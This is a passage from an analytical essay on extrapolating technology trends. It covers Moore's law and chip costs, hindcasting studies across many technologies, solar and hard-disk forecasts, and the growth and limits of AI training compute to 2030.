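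| Less area | Over 50% | Over 30% |
| Higher wafer cost | Under 25% | Under 30% |
| Lower cost per chip for the same design | 35–40% | 15% |

Over four generations, or about a decade, the minimum targets imply that density grows 16-fold under the final edition and only about 4-fold under its successor. IEEE's own forecast was lower still, with area falling by 20% per generation until 2025. A committee that had often been too cautious in the 1990s had halved its target for the number of doublings per decade, which was a better sign of the slowdown than any of the dates it gave for the end of scaling.

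### Whether transistors kept getting cheaper

Moore's original argument was about cost, so a trend in density that made transistors dearer would have missed its point. Holt, who ran Intel's manufacturing, made the case in 2016 that cost was still falling. He split it into two factors:

cost per transistor = cost per unit of area × area per transistor

The cost of each square millimetre had risen with every generation and was now rising faster, because finer features needed more steps and more expensive tools. But Intel had also increased density faster than usual, and Holt's chart showed the cost per transistor still falling on its historical trend. He estimated that the price per transistor had fallen 60,000-fold since Intel released its first microprocessor in 1971, which is a halving about every 2.8 years.

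The chart came from a presentation to Intel's investors, and outsiders had no way to check the costs behind it. Holt's reasoning is sound, but it depended on density continuing to rise faster than the cost of processing. Intel was relying on its 10-nanometre process to achieve this with a 2.7-fold increase in density, and that process was already late when Holt spoke.

Official statistics looked much worse. The US producer price index for microprocessors fell by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) argued that the index was wrong, and the paper's 2015 version estimated that prices had actually fallen by 43% a year. Over five years, prices would fall by 34% at the official rate and by 94% at the paper's rate.

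The difference arises because the index follows the price of each chip over time, so it can miss improvements that come from new chips. Suppose a processor costs $300, and a year later a new one that is twice as fast also costs $300. The index records the improvement if the manufacturer cuts the old chip's price to $150, but it records no change if the old chip stays at $300, even though a buyer now gets twice the speed for the same money. Byrne and colleagues found that Intel's list prices came to change much less over a chip's life during the 2000s, so the index probably became biased. They instead used a hedonic index, which uses the prices and performance of different chips to estimate what buyers pay for a given quality. The two indexes had agreed closely until 2004.

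This result supports Holt's case less than it seems to. Byrne and colleagues measured the price of performance, which can fall through better designs and more cores even if each transistor costs the same. The period they studied also ends before growth in transistor density slowed.

Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, also adjusted prices for quality but concluded that the declines in cost and price really had slowed. Researchers disagree partly about what the adjustment should include. Flamm found that a handful of chip characteristics explained 99% of the differences in benchmark performance between processors. Most of them also affect manufacturing cost, which he gave as a separate reason to include them in a price index. In a 2017 presentation, he warned that the data were getting worse, probably because the industry had consolidated, and that public US data did not exist.

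Intel's cost per transistor probably kept falling through the 14-nanometre generation, as Holt said. The case that it kept falling in later generations is much weaker. If a wafer costs 30% more and each chip takes 30% less area, the chip costs 9% less (1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91). With the 20% reduction in area that IEEE forecast up to 2025, the same increase in wafer cost would make the chip 4% more expensive.

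### Density, prices and dates in 2025 and 2026

TSMC does not publish its wafer prices. Press reports in 2025 mostly put an N2 wafer at about $30,000, while estimates for its 3-nanometre predecessor ranged from about $20,000 to $27,000. N2 fits about 15% more transistors in the same area. On those figures, the change in price per transistor was between a 3% fall and a 30% rise, whereas the price used to halve every few years.

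TSMC's next processes bring small gains in density. TSMC names them in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A14 stands for 1.4 nanometres. The last column of the table shows how much density would increase if the names were real dimensions.

| Step | Production | Gain in logic density | Gain implied by the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 to A14 | 2028 | 1.23 times | 2.04 times |
| A14 to A13 | 2029 | 1.06 times | 1.16 times |

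TSMC said in 2025 that A14 would increase logic density by more than 20% over N2, while TrendForce (2026) reported nearly 20%. A13 shrinks every dimension of A14 by about 3%, and TSMC (2026) also announced N2U, a 2028 version of N2 that is only 2% to 3% denser. Logic density grows about 1.3-fold from N2 in late 2025 to A13 in 2029, and at that pace it would take nine or ten years to double.

Intel plans larger steps from a lower starting point. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* lists 18A, which entered production in late 2025, at 1.3 times the density of the process before it, and 14A, due in about 2028, at 1.3 times the density of 18A. At that rate, density would double about every seven years.

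Production dates still slip a little. Tom's Hardware noted that A16, a version of N2 with its power wiring on the back of the chip, had moved from 2026 to 2027. TSMC said the process would be ready in 2026 and production volume depended on customers. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that developing a new generation, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Forecasts of transistor density to about 2030 can therefore be based on processes already in development, and there is little reason to prefer an extrapolated trend to the manufacturers' own plans.

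Chipmakers are getting much of their growth from using more silicon rather than shrinking transistors. Lithography machines can print a chip only up to a maximum size, called the reticle limit, so TSMC joins several chips in one package. In April 2026 it was producing packages 5.5 times that size and planned packages 14 times that size for 2028, with room for about ten large processors and twenty stacks of memory. That would multiply the number of transistors in a product by two and a half in about two years, far faster than density is increasing. It helps explain how the supply of AI computing power can grow quickly while transistors barely shrink. Larger chips were also one of Moore's sources of growth in 1975, but the cost of each square millimetre then stayed roughly the same from one generation to the next. Now customers buy more silicon and pay more for each square millimetre.

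## The record of extrapolation across many technologies

Moore's law is famous because it lasted, and trends that fade after several years rarely get a name. Judging extrapolation by the famous trends therefore invites survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived. A fairer test is to run a hindcast on every technology with usable data, making forecasts from only the data available at some past date and comparing them with what followed.

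### Six formulas and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Each series covered 10 to 39 years. For each past date, they fitted six formulas to the earlier data and used them to forecast the later costs.

Wright's law, the learning curve that Rhines applied to chips, relates cost to cumulative production and gave the most accurate forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was almost as accurate. A formula combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

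The two laws performed alike because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, which makes their forecasts nearly identical. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them adds little confidence. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the formulas.

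The errors grew steadily with the forecasting horizon. For example, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how large such errors should be. They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

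yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ (the drift) is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate because nothing in the model returns the cost to an earlier trend line. Ordinary regression, which METR used for its time horizons, instead treats each deviation from the line as temporary.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and extend the average change over the past m years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. Each future year brings a new shock, which adds K² to the variance, or τK² in total. The estimated drift is also slightly off, with a variance of K²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies that by τ². Together these give

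variance of the error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

With five years of data and a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 10 + 100/5 = 30. Suppose cost falls by about 10% a year and K is 0.10, as for titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal. The forecast cost after ten years is 37% of today's. The standard deviation is 0.10 × √30 ≈ 0.55, which corresponds to a factor of 1.7, so the cost has about a two-thirds chance of ending up between 21% and 64% of today's.

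Most of that uncertainty comes from estimating the drift. With 33 years of data instead of five, the bracketed term falls from 30 to 13. A forecaster also has to estimate K, and estimating it from only five yearly changes doubles the expected squared error.

Progress in real technologies is also autocorrelated, meaning that unusually fast years tend to follow fast years and slow years tend to follow slow ones. Shocks therefore reinforce each other more often than they cancel. Farmer and Lafond modeled this by adding a fraction θ of the previous year's shock to each year's change, and θ = 0.63 matched the errors best. In the titanium example, this raises the 30 to about 51 and widens the range to 18–75% of today's cost.

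### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made every forecast the data allowed, basing each one on five yearly changes in cost. Of the 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts. When the formula left out autocorrelation, it predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. The autocorrelation value of 0.63 is less certain than the overall pattern, because they chose it to fit these same errors, and direct estimates from the individual series averaged about 0.25.

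They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few of the series were long enough to test this. Forecasts also improved as they used more past data, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. This is a reason to be wary of fitting only the newest and steepest part of a trend, as some forecasters do with AI models released since 2024.

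The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A long series allows far more forecasts than a short one. By Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, a 79-year record for American milk accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts. They report that giving each technology equal weight does not change the results qualitatively, but many of the forecasts still overlap, so they are not independent.

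Survivorship bias is harder to correct for. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of data on cost and production, which excludes products that failed early. Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. They judged improvement from the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The hindcasts are therefore better evidence of how steadily improving technologies improve than of whether a new technology will keep improving.

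Few of the 53 technologies resemble AI. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals, and only five fell in cost by 30% a year or more: transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Technologies that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks to their costs.

### Solar power and forecasts that were too low

Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar module costs. Modules, the factory-made panels, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and extending the 10% yearly decline gives about $0.30 in 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or roughly $0.23 in the 2013 dollars used in the forecast. The forecast was about 30% too high, a small error given that its standard deviation was a factor of two.

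Official forecasts of how much solar capacity the world would build did much worse. The annual *World Energy Outlook* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, repeatedly projected that growth would stop. The table gives some of the IEA's projections and one from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, in gigawatts (GW) of new capacity a year.

| Forecast | Expected additions | Outcome |
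|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW in 2015 | 50 GW in 2015 |
| IEA, 2018 | Steady decline to 2035 | Nearly 600 GW in 2025 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | At most 125 GW a year through 2024 | About 135 GW in 2020 |

The early IEA figures come from *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) by Unearthed, Greenpeace's news unit. The 2018 projection comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). PV Tech reported the Wood Mackenzie forecast. The figure for 2025 is the IEA's own estimate, reported in pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

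*A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a post by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes how the IEA repeated the error each year by raising its starting point to match the latest installations, then again projecting roughly constant additions. But researchers at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, reviewed every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 and found the agency's projections of total energy demand largely accurate.

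The IEA replies that these scenarios show where existing policies lead and are not forecasts. That is a fair description of the method, and holding policy fixed will give low numbers whenever governments keep adding support. But it doesn't explain why commercial forecasters were also too low. BloombergNEF's 2019 forecast for 2021 was 124 to 157 GW, which it later raised to 160 to 209 GW. pv magazine reported that the IEA's 2025 *Outlook* again has a scenario in which additions stall near their 2024 level, this time because power grids struggle to absorb more solar. That scenario could be right, since growth in additions will slow eventually.

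Extending the exponential trend would also have given the wrong answer for solar output. Farmer and Lafond noted that simple extrapolation had solar supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027, but they warned that production departs from exponential growth more readily than cost does. In 2024 all renewables together supplied about a third of electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar will miss that date by years. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, instead forecast solar output with S-curves. They had validated this method on past data, but their 90% range for 2050 still runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold spread.

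Baumgärtner and Farmer improved on a single trend line for cost by extrapolating its components separately, much as Moore did in 1975. Since 1990, the cost of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar farm have both fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines became about 4% cheaper each year, but the cost of installing and connecting them did not fall, probably because larger turbines are harder to put up. Wind power should therefore approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar falls to about $8 by 2050. An extrapolation of wind's total cost would miss that floor. If costs depend on cumulative production rather than time, solar would fall only to $12 to $15, because installations cannot keep growing at their present rate.

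### Hard disks and a forecast that was too high

In 2003, the amount of data that could fit on a given area of hard disk was doubling every year. Kryder and Kim (2009) projected hard disk technology forward to 2020 to see whether newer kinds of memory could replace it. Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, expected a laptop-sized drive with two disks to hold more than 40 terabytes by 2020, according to The Register (2014).

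By late 2014, most disks of that size held about 0.5 TB. Reaching 20 TB per disk by 2020 would have taken 40-fold growth in six years, or 85% a year. The two-disk laptop drives on sale in 2020 held 2 TB, or 1 TB per disk, so the forecast was 20 times too high. Even in March 2026, Seagate's largest drives stored just over 4 TB per disk (Bassani, 2026, *As data grows, Mozaic keeps scaling with it*), and those disks have about twice the area of laptop disks. The drives reach 44 TB by stacking about ten disks.

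The slowdown began before the 2011 floods in Thailand shut disk factories, so the floods don't fully explain it. By 2014, storage cost more than seven times what the earlier trend implied. The successor technology, which uses a laser to heat each spot on the disk as the drive writes to it, reached volume production only in the 2020s. Seagate demonstrated 6.5 TB per disk in the laboratory in 2024 and expects to demonstrate 10 TB by 2028, or growth of about 11% a year.

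Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough idea of how unlikely this miss was. Their hard-disk series covers 20 years of costs and has a K of 0.32. For an 11-year forecast with autocorrelation, one standard deviation is a factor of six. If density is about as unpredictable as cost, a shortfall by a factor of 20 or more should happen in roughly one forecast in twenty, so realistic error bars would have allowed for it. Kryder and Kim's comparison was more accurate than their density forecast, since hard disks were still the cheaper way to store large amounts of data in 2020.

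### Sudden jumps

Progress can also jump above its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technology trends and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct, or carry current without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new material raised it by about 57 degrees, equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

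Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events each produced a clear jump of more than a century. One was the development of nuclear weapons, which advanced explosive energy per unit of weight by about 7,000 years. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. Even in this sample, a given trend had a large, clear jump only about once per thousand years.

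Jumps shift the trend line upwards, and some also change its slope. After 1987, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, and after the invention of printing, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43.

Jumps of at least ten years' progress appeared in 13 of 16 trends in single product features, such as the height of buildings, but in only two of six trends that tracked how well a product did its job. A builder with enough money can choose to set a height record, while better all-round performance usually needs many improvements at once. Six trends are too few to establish that this difference holds generally.

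AI Impacts looked for jumps equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It found none in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won the main competition in 2012. This is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it seems, because ten years is a very high threshold for a fast trend. If a quantity doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump means 17 doublings, or more than 100,000-fold growth. A sudden tenfold gain would throw off most forecasts but equal only about two years of progress at that rate.

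### Abilities instead of costs

Both hindcasting studies measured costs, but the most important AI forecasts are about abilities. The record of checked forecasts of abilities covers only a few years. Costs are easier to compare across technologies, but they can hide changes in quality, such as how much more a television does today than one did in 1960.

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied the performance of electronic components directly, using 1.74 million records from two distributors' catalogues. For 29 measures, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that the best 1% of products reached. They counted an increase of more than about 26% between successive observations as a large advance. Of the episodes of large advance, 78% lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with a large advance, the first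 year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average, though selecting periods this way inflates that share.

The performance of these components often rose in steps, even where the long-run trend looked steady. A line fitted over ten years can therefore be about right for the decade but badly wrong for the next year. M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether data on the mix of products and on competition between manufacturers would help to predict the next step. Across 204 measures, forecasts that included these data were no better than those based on the history of the best products alone.

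## The growth of computing power used to train AI

Training compute grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law until about 2010. In May 2018, OpenAI reported that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Forecasts that extrapolated this trend would have been wrong almost immediately, but training compute kept growing exponentially at a lower rate.

### The 3.4-month line

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the computing power used to train AI had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, compared with the sevenfold growth that a two-year doubling time would have produced. Its chart ran from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017. The chart included results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute.

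Where a paper described the system fully, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed that it assumed the run achieved, usually a third. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), which gives

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

Counting directly gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with 300,000-fold growth.

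*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives a figure of about 1.6 × 10²³ operations for training AlphaGo Zero. GPT-4 came out 65 months after AlphaGo Zero, in March 2023. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, the largest training run would by then have used about 9 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of about 4,000. Compute had doubled every nine months between the two systems.

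How far an extrapolation misses depends on the height of the trend line as well as its slope. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) drew a lower line with the same doubling time, and it overshoots GPT-4's training compute by a factor of about 80. The large gap between the two lines equals only about 19 months of growth at that rate.

Most of the early growth came from spending more to use more chips at once. From 2012 to 2014, most results came from training on one to eight GPUs. By 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100, and then specialised chips and new training methods made still larger runs practical. A laboratory can go from two chips to a few hundred by spending more. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth later slowed because early experiments were small relative to the computing power already available, whereas runs beyond about 10²² operations needed large dedicated clusters.

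The last points on the chart also made the trend look steeper. Unusually, AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to generate its own training data by playing simulated games. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, although the trend line implied nine doublings.

OpenAI warned that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that physics would limit their efficiency, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, was bolder and told a US House committee, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years".

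### Two warnings about cost

Within two months, Carey responded by questioning how long anyone could afford this growth. Compute per experiment was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, the cost would reach $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five to six. Hardware a thousand times cheaper would add only three or four years to these estimates.

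He called these dates upper bounds, and the trend ended long before them. At his growth rates, the largest experiment of mid-2020 would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas Lohn and Musser thought GPT-3 had likely cost $4.6 million. Developers stopped keeping up with the trend while they could still afford to, so affordability gave a latest possible date for the trend's end but little guidance about the actual date.

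Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in January 2022 using cloud prices. They extrapolated that the largest training run would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have done so.

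Growth had already slowed by the time of GPT-3, which used less than a fifth of the compute that their trend line implied, although they also wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" until then. Their prediction of what would follow was less accurate. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised systems, and less on brute force. Fourteen months later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was trained with nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

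They also greatly overestimated chip supply. They estimated that about 35 million AI accelerators were reaching data centres each year, while noting that this probably overstated the supply available for training. Epoch AI's later sales data show that Nvidia sold fewer than a million of its main AI chips in 2022.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI re-estimated the trend in 2024 with a much larger database. Epoch counts a model as notable if it is highly cited, historically important, widely used or the best on a recognised benchmark. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets, with doubling times calculated from the growth rates.

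| Models counted | Period, to May 2024 | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | From 2010 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 (5.5–6.4) |
| Ten largest at the time | From 2010 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 (4.8–5.2) |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | From 2018 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 (5.2–6.5) |
| Ten largest, with them | From 2018 | 3.3 (2.8–4.1) | 7.0 (5.9–8.1) |
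| Notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5 (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 (3.3–4.2) |
| Ten largest language models | From mid-2020 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 (4.2–7.4) |

The estimated growth rate depends more on the choice of models than the intervals indicate. Including two AlphaGo systems from 2017 lengthens the estimated doubling time for the later period from about six months to seven, because they raise the apparent starting level. Training compute for language models grew almost as fast as OpenAI's earlier trend line, but these models started small, and their growth slowed once they caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind. Deep learning as a whole may have followed the same pattern between 2012 and 2018.

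Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4- to 5-fold growth a year gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations for March 2023, a range that includes the estimate for GPT-4. This is a weak test, because the data used to calculate the growth rate included GPT-4. A proper hindcast would use only models released before GPT-3. For those, Epoch AI found annual growth of 3.2-fold across all notable models and 6.9-fold for the ten largest. These rates give forecasts for GPT-4 of 0.8 to 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within about a factor of three of the estimate of its actual training compute. That is respectable for a forecast nearly three years ahead, and far more accurate than extrapolating the 3.4-month doubling time.

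Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now puts growth at 5-fold a year for the largest language models since 2020, and another Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold. The evidence for the recent part of that trend is thin because companies have stopped publishing training details. Epoch AI inferred the compute of several models from their benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

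The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used an estimated total of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4 would have given almost exactly that many by then, and fivefold growth would have given about 9 × 10²⁶.

OpenAI's models departed from the trend. Each major GPT release had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, which would have put GPT-5 at 10²⁷ operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 instead used less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the initial stage of learning from large amounts of data. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Further training in step-by-step reasoning was also bringing large gains for much less compute. Josh You did not expect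 a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations until 2027, whereas fivefold yearly growth from GPT-4 would have reached that size in August 2025.

### More chips, faster chips and longer training

Training compute is the product of three quantities:

training compute = number of chips × achieved speed per chip × training time

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each, using peak chip speed and the ten largest models at each point since 2018. The ranges in brackets run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

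| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doubling time | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 (1.50–1.91) | 16 months | 40% |
| Longer training | 1.53 (1.37–1.71) | 20 months | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 (1.36–1.48) | 24 months | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, below the total of 4.2-fold, because some models lack data on at least one of the three quantities. Developers may also have achieved a slightly larger share of their chips' peak speed each year, but data on this are available for only 22 models.

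Longer training has the clearest limit. Suppose a run has to finish by a fixed date and uses the chips and algorithms available when it starts. An earlier start gives more training time but locks in worse technology. If the technology improves at a continuous rate g, a run of length t achieves useful work in proportion to

t · e^(−gt)

which is greatest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and chips 1.35 times as cost-effective. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, it would be under six months.

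The training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and should reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stops growing and nothing replaces that growth, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, gives a similar estimate from hardware alone. It compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which had about 24,000 chips, with one planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, which would have 400,000 to 500,000 faster chips. The comparison implies that the speed of the largest training systems is growing 3.55-fold a year.

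Faster chips depend partly on a source of growth that will run out, much like the "cleverness" Moore identified in 1975. Chips can do more operations per second if each number takes up fewer bits. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, using fewer bits cut the power needed for a given amount of training eightfold over ten years, while more efficient hardware cut it 12-fold. Standard calculations once used 32 bits and many now use 8. Three more halvings would reduce each number to a single bit, and training would fail well before that. AI chip performance per dollar has also improved by 49% a year since 2023, but unevenly. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

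The number of chips depends on how much money, manufacturing capacity and electricity a developer can obtain, and has no natural ceiling of this kind.

### One run, one company and the world

A company has much more computing power than its biggest training run requires, because most of it goes to experiments and answering users. The table measures hardware in H100-equivalents, which express its speed relative to Nvidia's H100 chip.

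| Quantity | Recent estimate | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ operations (2025) | 5-fold a year since 2020 | 5 months |
| Largest data centre | 1.5 million H100s (November 2026) | 3.3-fold a year since August 2024 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's total | 1.7 million H100s (end of 2025) | 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025 | 6 months |
| All AI chips ever sold | 20 million H100s (end of 2025) | 3-fold in 2025 | 8 months |
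| AI chips sold each quarter | – | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | 9 months |

At a third of peak speed, OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025 could in principle have completed a training run the size of Grok 4's in about ten days. The size of the largest run is therefore partly a choice, and it can stall while a company's computing power grows, as happened with GPT-5.

The last row is Epoch AI's estimate from October 2026. Quarterly sales grew about 6-fold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100, and growth has since slowed to 2.5-fold a year. It may have slowed further, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation of Nvidia chips. The doubling time of seven months that Epoch AI published in January 2026 was for total installed capacity since 2022, so it included the 2023 surge.

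Growth in sales of computing power comes from higher spending and better performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been rising by about 70% a year. Combined with the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar, this gives 2.5-fold growth a year. Without growth in spending, sales would double only about every 1.7 years.

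Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Carey had assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment. No known training run has cost close to that much, but OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, so his limit would be too low today.

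### Whether growth can continue to 2030

In November 2026 Epoch AI judged that the trends in training compute, cost and data-centre power "appear set to continue through 2030". By a rough calculation, fourfold yearly growth from Grok 4 would lead to a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations at the start of 2030. Completing it in nine months, with chips running at a third of their peak speed, would take about 33 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

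Chip supply looks sufficient for the training run if sales keep growing. If the total number of installed chips, measured in H100-equivalents, rises 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 700 million by the end of 2029, and the run will need less than 5% of it. If the total grows only 1.5-fold a year, the run will need about a third of it, which no single developer is likely to get.

Electricity is a tighter limit. The largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds 1.5 million H100-equivalents and draws close to a gigawatt. The run would need about 20 gigawatts at that efficiency. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power each year while tripling its electricity use, and three more years of efficiency gains at that rate would reduce the requirement to about 9 gigawatts. The world's AI chips together drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026.

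It would also be hard to put so many chips in one place by about April 2029, when the run would have to start. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months, and at that pace it would reach 33 million H100-equivalents in mid-2029. But Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to have 3.7 million by January 2028, is well below that pace. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so most sites due in early 2028 should already be under way. Developers would probably have to link several sites.

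The chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results, so beyond some point, adding more of them mostly adds waiting time. Lohn and Musser listed this congestion as one of three reasons to expect a slowdown, along with cost and chip supply. New training methods have raised this limit before. It made very large runs unattractive between 2014 and 2016, until researchers found ways to process more data between exchanges. The supply of training data is a fourth constraint, and it affects how much a developer would gain from a very large run.

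Money may be the first constraint on this growth. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train in 2025. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $300 million in mid-2025 to about $80 billion by the start of 2030, twice Anthropic's annualized spending on all its computing in late 2026.

Epoch AI itself gave an argument for an earlier slowdown in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and their computing power was growing faster than the world's. If theirs quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. Maintaining fourfold growth would then require total spending to rise about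 2.7-fold a year, even if chips keep improving at their recent rate. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach $7 trillion in 2029, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) converted OpenAI's internal spending forecasts into computing power and found that growth would stay near its past rate until about 2028 and then slow. They focus mainly on how much this slowdown would delay gains in AI abilities.

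Events up to December 2026 fit the first half of these arguments, but it is too early to test the second. Anthropic's spending on computing was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, so neither had slowed much. The world's total grew 2.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's latest count, slightly below the roughly 3-fold it had expected in May. The two companies' room to grow is therefore shrinking about as fast as Epoch AI predicted. Investment may tighten before chip supply does. In June, Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter of 2026 the five largest cloud companies would be spending more on construction and equipment than their operations brought in. If spending levelled off, the stock of chips would still grow for years, but much more slowly than needed to sustain the fivefold yearly growth in training compute.

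## Neural scaling laws

AI developers pay for larger training runs because they expect better models, and neural scaling laws estimate how much better. A scaling law relates a model's loss to its size, data and training compute. It doesn't include dates, so a forecaster also needs a forecast of compute to predict when a model will reach a given loss.

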